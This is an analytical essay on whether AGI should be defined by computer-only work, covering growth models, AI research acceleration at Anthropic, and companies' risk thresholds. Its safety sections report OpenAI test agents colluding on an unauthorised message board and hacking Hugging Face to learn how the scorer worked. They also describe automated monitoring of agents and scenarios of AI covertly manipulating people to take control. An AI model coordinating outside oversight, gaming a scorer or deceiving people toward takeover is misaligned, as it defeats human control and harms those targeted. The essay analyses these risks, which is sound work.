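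Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a much more dramatic result by defining AGI more broadly. In his model, AGI can do all valuable work, including physical work through machines it controls. He divides work into two kinds. Output can't keep rising unless the amount of bottleneck work keeps growing or its price rises without limit. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can grow without more of it. Once AI does all the bottleneck work, output grows as fast as computing power, and workers' share of income shrinks towards zero.

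Restrepo's examples of bottleneck and supplementary work fit poorly with a definition of AGI based on computer work. The bottlenecks include feeding and housing people, producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and delivering goods. The supplementary work includes design, literature and customer support, all of which people can do from home. Science and decision-making are also bottlenecks, so not all remote work is supplementary. But an AI that could do only remote work would leave many bottlenecks in place, so Restrepo's result wouldn't follow.

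Marc Bara's *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* changes that one assumption and lets some physical tasks remain impossible to automate. Bara sets the elasticity at 1, the dividing line in the table above, and gives cognitive and physical work equal weight. Output then grows at half the rate of computing power for as long as people do the physical work, and those people receive half of all income. If computing power grows by about 22% a year, output grows by roughly 10% a year without any robots. So growth can be very fast even if some physical tasks are never automated, provided that the elasticity isn't below 1.

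In Bara's numerical example, AI takes over cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. Neither figure is a useful forecast, because the example pairs the whole world's AI computing power with only 500,000 workers and assumes that physical tasks need ten million times as much computing as cognitive ones.

### Fast growth from partial automation

Growth may be rapid even with bottlenecks. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports results from GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, which builds in bottlenecks with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6. In the model, annual growth could still exceed 20% once AI can do 30% of economically useful tasks, close to the 34% that Barnett counted as remote.

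One version of the model includes three obstacles meant to slow growth. Developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors are unsure how far automation can go, and displaced workers never change tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak.

This result is consistent with the ceilings, because a ceiling limits how far output rises, not how quickly. At an elasticity of 0.6, unlimited remote work raises output to about 1.9 times today's. Getting there in four years would mean growth of about 17% a year, after which growth would stop. In GATE, growth continues because AI goes on to automate the remaining tasks. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that the model leaves out the robots this would require, so past the first third of tasks we can learn little from it about a world where AI can do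 only remote work.

They also call the default results "far too aggressive to be plausible". In the model, the world economy grew by 23% in 2027, and the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion. The model is mainly useful for showing that a low elasticity doesn't by itself rule out a few years of extraordinary growth.

### Why Acemoglu's estimate is so small

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) predicts far less than any of these models. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts his estimate at about 0.06 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, or well under 1% over ten years. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and got 0.7 percentage points a year, more than ten times as much.

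Acemoglu estimated the effect of the AI of the time over the next ten years, and he expected that it could profitably take over only a small number of tasks. Barnett, Jones and Tonetti all start from AI that already does every remote task. Acemoglu's estimate is therefore not evidence that meeting a computer-work definition of AGI would have little effect. If he turned out to be right about the decade, the most likely reason would be that no system met the definition, or that companies were slow to use one that did.

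Slow adoption deserves more weight than it gets in these models. AI can meet a definition based on what it could do years before most employers change how they work, and official growth figures might look ordinary in the meantime. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), even inventions as important as the internet seem to have left the long-run growth rate of the US economy at about 2% a year. Without those inventions, growth might have fallen below 2%.

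### How firm is the physical bottleneck?

The case for a low ceiling weakens if people can shift their spending towards things that need little physical work. The forum post *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* argues that they can. As people get richer, they spend more on products that are expensive for their weight, such as computer chips and medical devices. Much of the cost of these products is research, design and skilled labour, which AI could make cheaper. People need only so many houses, so growth may depend less on building than it seems.

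This is a good argument against treating bricks and concrete as the limit. It works less well for in-person care, which people tend to want more of as they age, because cheaper medical equipment doesn't help with tasks like feeding a patient.

AI could also make in-person workers more productive. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that machines in Jones and Tonetti's model can do a task but can't help a person do it. An electrician whose AI system plans the job, orders the parts and fills in the paperwork would finish more jobs a week. In Barnett's equation, such a gain is the same as an increase in N, so making every in-person worker 50% more productive would raise the ceiling from 1.5 times to about 2.3 times. Coey adds that digital workers might remove the model's main drag on growth, the slow improvement of human labour, because investors can increase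 their numbers at will. But this would help only with tasks digital workers can do, and they can't do in-person tasks without robots.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that the slow growth in Jones's work comes almost entirely from the low elasticity and hardly at all from the pace of automation, and that Jones underestimates how general AI will be. The first point is right, as the table of elasticities suggests. The second is a reason to expect AI to do more than remote work, but it doesn't increase the economic effect of automating remote work alone.

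Automating remote work might also leave bottlenecks within it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies human checking as the last one. If AI does 99% of a job and a person has to verify the result, the remaining 1% limits how much gets done. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, automating 99% of the economy would multiply output by about 7 at an elasticity of 0.3 and by 100 at 0.5, so a 1% bottleneck would still allow enormous growth. But automating remote work would cover only a third of the economy, and if a person has to approve every AI-written contract or design, even the 18% gain is too high an estimate.

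## Does a computer-only definition understate or sharpen the risks?

People who treat AGI as a warning sign disagree about whether a definition that leaves out physical work makes it a better one. Some think it does, because an AI system doesn't need a body to speed up AI research, break into computers or manipulate people. Others think a computer-only definition understates the danger, because some of the worst outcomes become possible only when machines can also run power stations, factories and armies. Still others think remote work is the wrong thing to measure, since most of it, such as bookkeeping and logo design, has little to do with danger.

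### AI research is computer work

AI researchers write code, run experiments on distant computers and interpret the results, all of which a person could do from home. Unlike other remote work, this work produces better AI systems, which can then do more of the research. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, from 80,000 Hours, explains that each new model may then arrive sooner than the last, leaving people less time to check that it is safe before it helps build the next one. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without people. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that nobody had achieved this yet, but that it "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for", according to The Decoder.

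Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a measure Anthropic now publishes of how far its AI research and development has been automated. The measure uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0, where people do everything, to level 5, where the AI finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution with nobody involved. At level 3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leading" the work, it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or 4, and none was at level 5.

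Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from Slack messages and other internal records, so the 26% figure could be well off. But rating errors alone probably don't explain a rise from almost nothing in six months.

OpenAI similarly said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), a person still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. An intern would need about that much help, and such a system is far from recursive self-improvement.

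Speeding up one part of a job speeds up the whole job by less. Anthropic's engineers shipped about eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they used to, but The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code had become the bottleneck. If writing code takes half of an engineer's time and becomes eight times faster, the same job takes 0.5 + 0.5/8, or 56%, of the original time, so the engineer works only about 1.8 times as fast overall.

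### What METR found at Anthropic

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to late October 2026, and estimated that the company's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

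That number depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a blog summary of the findings, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 for other ways of analysing the data, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would account for part of the apparent speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

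The estimate also includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. Anthropic's technical document for Haiku 5.5 reported a speed-up of 1.7 times, and METR says its own figure is higher because it has data on newer models. Outsiders can't repeat the calculation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check most of the reasoning about AI's contribution either. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, saying that publishing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. This is a fair reason, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement.

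According to Infobae, METR thinks its estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better by comparison. But the estimate could soon be too low if Anthropic automates more of its research.

### How much faster do the researchers have to be?

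Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why, if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.

AI capability grows through more computing power for training and through better methods, which get more out of the same computing power. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration, so the extra speed has to come from methods. Suppose each source used to add one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four, methods must now add three units, three times as much as before. If methods used to add twice as much as computing power, they must now add 2.5 times as much as before. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

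Finding better methods takes both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that the elasticity of substitution between them is 1. AI would then have to multiply what researchers get done by four to double the rate of discovery, and by nine to triple it. She raises this four-to-nine range to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner and each new one takes more work.

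Cotra points out that ten times is close to the speed-up of about 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported in informal Slack polls. METR treated those polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's speed-up isn't the company's. The match between a rough model and a casual poll is therefore not very persuasive.

The result also depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, as the estimates of economic growth do. If it were 0.5 and both inputs had equal weight, even unlimited research labour could only double the rate of discovery, because computing power for experiments would limit progress, so methods could never improve 2.5 times as fast. If METR is right about the doubling, then either computing power is less of a bottleneck than this example assumes, or AI also helps researchers choose better experiments.

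Whether the speed-up will feed on itself depends on how quickly good ideas run out. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability doubles research labour. If the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, it takes three-quarters of the time, and progress keeps accelerating. If it takes three times as much work, it takes 50% longer, and progress slows down. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued from the evidence available then that progress could keep accelerating. METR saw no sign of a serious obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study and isn't confident.

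Cotra says that a naive extrapolation of the trend leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, makes much the same extrapolation, but notes that it could fail if the estimates are wrong, a bottleneck appears, or companies stop. One year of data from one company is a weak basis for the extrapolation. But the risk matters even if the extrapolation is wrong, because a steady doubling already halves the time people have to find problems in each model.

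People are also seeing less of the work. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents at a time were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint. An automatic monitor checked every action, usually within seconds, and blocked roughly 21,000 of the more than a billion decisions it analysed that month, or about one in 47,000. A separate system picked out about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of them to people. AI therefore does most of the supervision, and a flaw that the monitors share with the agents could go unnoticed.

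### Hacking and persuasion

Hacking also requires no body. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation, published that August, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack was mostly an attempt to learn how the test's scorer worked. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, though not to hack Hugging Face, so the incident is weak evidence about whether AI systems would attack anyone unprompted. But it shows that they can coordinate a real attack at a scale few human groups could match.

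The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), which found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity is a smaller step than handing over a password or breaking the law, so the result doesn't transfer directly to manipulation, though the skills overlap.

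By late 2026, AI systems were speeding up AI research, hacking real companies and out-arguing experts, while humanoid robots still couldn't load a dishwasher. People relying on an all-work definition of AGI would have had no warning of these AI abilities. This is the main argument that a computer-work definition sharpens the risks, and it is a strong one. But people relying on a computer-work definition set at 90% would have had no warning either, because the best AI system passed only 41% of the freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index in November.

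### Who would keep the power on?

The argument that a computer-only definition understates the danger starts from AI systems' dependence on people. The systems run on chips in buildings that need electricity, cooling and spare parts, all of which people provide. A hostile AI that killed everybody would soon shut down too. If so, the most extreme danger can't arrive until robots can do this work, and a milestone that ignores robots doesn't show when that will be.

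Cotra made the argument precise in January 2026 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She proposed watching for a "completely self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems that, with their supporting machinery, could keep copying themselves if every human suddenly died. To keep running, this population would have to repair its power supply and buildings. To grow, it would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips onto them and build new data centres and power plants. Eventually it would also need new science, as its sources of energy and materials ran out.

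She also replied that AI systems could get some people to provide what they need by manipulating or coercing them, perhaps in secret. They might even take over the world and keep control of it while people still did key physical jobs, just as rulers have always depended on others to grow their food and carry their weapons. Dependence on people would stop an AI from killing everyone, at least for a while, but wouldn't necessarily stop it from taking control.

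An AI limited to computer work could get physical tasks done mostly through ordinary office skills. A technician who replaces a failed power unit works from an order, is paid by a company, and may never learn who placed the order. Forged instructions could send a delivery to the wrong site. An AI could also guide an unskilled person through a repair by headset, as with the plumber's helper. Amodei's definition of powerful AI already includes abilities like these.

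The reply is convincing for small jobs and less so for large ones. Hiring one technician under false pretences is easy, but keeping the chip industry running would take a huge number of people in many countries, for years, and some of them would notice what was going on. Those workers could refuse to continue, and a government could disconnect a data centre. A hostile AI that relies on people therefore has to stay hidden or frighten them into cooperating until it can manage without them. Its dependence gives people time to respond, probably a good deal if somebody notices early.

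In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten, while Timothy B. Lee, who writes about AI, thinks it might never happen. One issue they discuss is tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have but never write down. Chip plants rely on plenty of it, and language models learn mainly from written text.

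An all-work definition wouldn't settle when AI can manage without people either, because a few very capable robots could satisfy it while people still ran nearly every mine and power plant. Cotra's milestone instead depends on how widely companies have deployed the machines. She considers this an advantage because she expects companies in the AI supply chain to automate within a couple of years of being able to.

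### Novices in a laboratory

The danger from biological weapons might also depend on physical skill, because somebody has to do the laboratory work. The best test so far is a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues (not the Epoch AI team) published in February 2026. They gave 153 novices a sequence of laboratory tasks and let some of them use AI models. The core sequence was completed by 5.2% of the people with AI help and 6.6% of the people without it.

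If the two groups were about equal in size, that is four people against five. With so few successes, the usual margin of error runs from AI help roughly doubling the success rate to it wiping out nearly all the successes, so the trial is only weak evidence that AI's advice doesn't make up for a lack of lab training. The models also dated from mid-2025, and much better ones have come out since. We can learn little from the trial about what a trained biologist, who already has the lab skills, could do with a current model.

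The trial shows how a computer-work definition could overstate one danger. An AI might know everything in the biology textbooks and do every desk job in a laboratory, and novices using it might still fail at the bench.

### Robots that build robots

The physical danger that would change the world most is a feedback loop in robot production, which Davidson and Hadshar describe in *The industrial explosion*, published in 2025 at the research group Forethought. They suggest that once robots can do all physical work, they can build more and better robots, which then build more, much like the feedback loop in AI research. They call the paper a rough research note and aren't very confident in its methods or conclusions.

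*The industrial explosion* predicts that physical output will grow in stages. At first, without robots, AI systems would direct human workers and make them more productive, which the paper argues could raise output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the human workers, and later much smaller machines, built atom by atom, would reproduce faster than robots can.

The claim about human workers is the hardest to accept. Even if every remote worker took an in-person job, the number of in-person workers would rise by only about half. Each would have to produce between six and seven times as much as an in-person worker does today. AI might manage that in a factory by redesigning the product and the assembly line, but a headset won't make a nurse or a plumber six times faster. The required increase is also far above the one-off gains of 1.2 to 3 times total output that automating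 remote work seems likely to bring.

The reasoning is more solid once robots can do everything, because it is mostly arithmetic. A million robots that double in number every year become about a billion in ten years. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, because better robots work faster, ten doublings take just under two years. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill of Forethought, discusses the case for weekly doubling. At that speed the number of robots would grow a million-fold in 20 weeks, so natural resources would soon stop the growth, and the paper discusses those limits too.

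The danger depends on which country first achieves rapid industrial growth with robots. Suppose a country with a quarter of the world's output doubles it every year while the rest of the world grows by 3%. It would overtake all other countries combined in about 20 months. Davidson and MacAskill ask whether a leading country could use such growth to gain a decisive advantage, and whether an authoritarian state might lose the race to AGI but still win the industrial race. In that case, defining AGI by computer work would have directed attention to the wrong event and perhaps the wrong country. This growth could start once robots are good enough, but the robots of 2026 are nowhere near that level.

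### What people lose when robots can do their jobs

People have influence partly because others need their work. Workers can strike, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI replaced only remote work, accountants and programmers would lose this kind of influence, but nurses, electricians, soldiers and other in-person workers would keep it and would probably be better paid. That economy could be very unequal without anybody being able to run it alone.

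Physical automation would remove that protection. In Restrepo's model, where AGI does physical work too, workers' share of income shrinks towards zero. Cotra describes a stage at which every country relies on a fully automated military. A government in that position wouldn't need its citizens to work, fight or pay much tax, and it isn't obvious what would make it listen to them. A few people who own or command the machines could create this danger even if the AI isn't hostile.

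Automating only computer work could weaken workers' bargaining power even before robots can do physical work. Displaced office workers would compete for in-person jobs, and a striking bus driver is easier to replace when thousands of former analysts are looking for work. But workers would lose much more bargaining power if employers didn't need people at all, and the computer-only definition doesn't cover that stage. On bargaining power, the people who say the definition understates the risks have the better case.

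### Is remote work the wrong thing to measure?

For most kinds of work, an AI doesn't become more dangerous by being able to do more of it, though both sides so far have assumed that it does. An AI that files every tax return in America is worth a lot of money and threatens few people beyond the tax preparers whose jobs it takes. Another AI could be hopeless at tax returns but dangerously good at breaking into computers.

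The share of remote work an AI can do can be a poor measure of how dangerous it is. As a rough calculation, suppose the leading laboratories employ 10,000 American researchers at ten times the average wage. Together they would earn as much as 100,000 average workers. All remote-capable jobs earn 46% of wages, or as much as 72 million average workers. An AI that replaced all 10,000 researchers and did nothing else would therefore have automated only about 0.14% of remote work, measured by wages. But AI would then be doing the research that improves AI, which is the feedback loop that worries people most.

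One answer is to define milestones by the dangerous abilities themselves. Cotra does this for two areas that she expects to determine how fast everything else advances: AI research, and AI production, which covers the chips, factories and power plants that AI runs on. In Planned Obsolescence she defines three levels for each by asking what would happen if all the people stopped work. At adequacy, AI could make at least some progress alone. At parity, losing the AI would slow progress more than losing the people. At supremacy, progress would speed up if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner now makes a computer play worse.

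The table applies the levels to an invented laboratory that makes 100 units of progress a year when people and AI work together.

| Progress without people | Progress without AI | Level reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | None |
| 5 | 60 | Adequacy |
| 65 | 60 | Parity |
| 105 | 60 | Supremacy |

METR's estimates imply the figure of 60 for Anthropic. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI the pace would fall from 2 times its earlier level to 1.2 times, or 60% of the current pace. It would probably fall further, because the easy ideas have already been found. To reach parity, Anthropic's AI would have to sustain more than about 60% of the current pace without any researchers. Parity looks a long way off, because METR, according to McCandlish, concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

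Cotra thought research adequacy was very close and said she wouldn't be totally shocked if it had already happened. She expected parity perhaps two years after adequacy, and supremacy within another year. Production would follow at a pace set mainly by how fast companies could build robots and put AI to work. Her milestones therefore keep the division between computer work and physical work, but apply it only where it affects how fast AI can grow.

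The weakness of adequacy as a milestone is that nobody will test for it. A company whose AI could only just do research without humans would have no reason to send its researchers home, so the milestone could pass unnoticed. Parity and supremacy are easier to notice, but they come later, when there is less time to react.

### The companies' own thresholds

AI companies have also written down abilities that they would treat as dangerous, and unlike a definition of AGI, these thresholds can commit a company to safeguards. Anthropic's threshold for AI research, which Cotra quotes from the July 2026 version of its safety policy, is met when the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work, and the increase plausibly comes from AI rather than from something like extra computing power. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic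 plans to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development by the time it reaches this threshold, and to have made its models harder to steal.

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, a claim that METR (2026) reviewed in May. In August the company said its models hadn't reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning line. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its public offering filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, which Cotra thinks it has already met.

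They disagree partly about the baseline. METR compared the recent pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, but Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, which could be higher. METR's best estimate of 1.9 is also just short of 2. The policy's wording slightly favours Cotra, because it counts progress the company expects as well as progress it has observed, and METR saw nothing likely to slow Anthropic down over the next year. It is uncomfortable that the company being measured wrote the test, holds the evidence and decides whether it has passed.

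OpenAI has thresholds for its models' hacking ability. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" as a precaution, according to the model's system card. On 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). That was seven weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so at least one serious incident happened before the strongest warning.

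| Milestone | What it would have signalled in 2026 |
|---|---|
| All-work definitions | Nothing |
| Computer-work definition set at 90% | Nothing |
| Mollick's definition, most intellectual tasks on a computer | "Almost" reached, in November |
| Cotra's self-sufficient AI population | Nothing |
| Cotra's adequacy in AI research | Unclear, because nobody has run the test |
| OpenAI's thresholds for hacking | "High" in February, "Critical" in September |
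| Anthropic's threshold for AI research | Possibly an early warning in July, and "may imminently meet" in November |

The thresholds for particular abilities gave the year's earliest and most useful signals, but they can also trigger warnings too early. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without being sure that it was, and people may stop paying attention if companies issue many precautionary warnings.

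The other weakness of thresholds is that they only cover dangers somebody has thought of. A threshold for hacking measures how well a model hacks, and wouldn't necessarily catch 1,200 agents setting up a message board to work together. A system that can do 90% of remote work can presumably do most of the harmful things a person could do with a computer, so a broad definition has a better chance of covering dangers that nobody listed, though it would cover many of them only after they had appeared.
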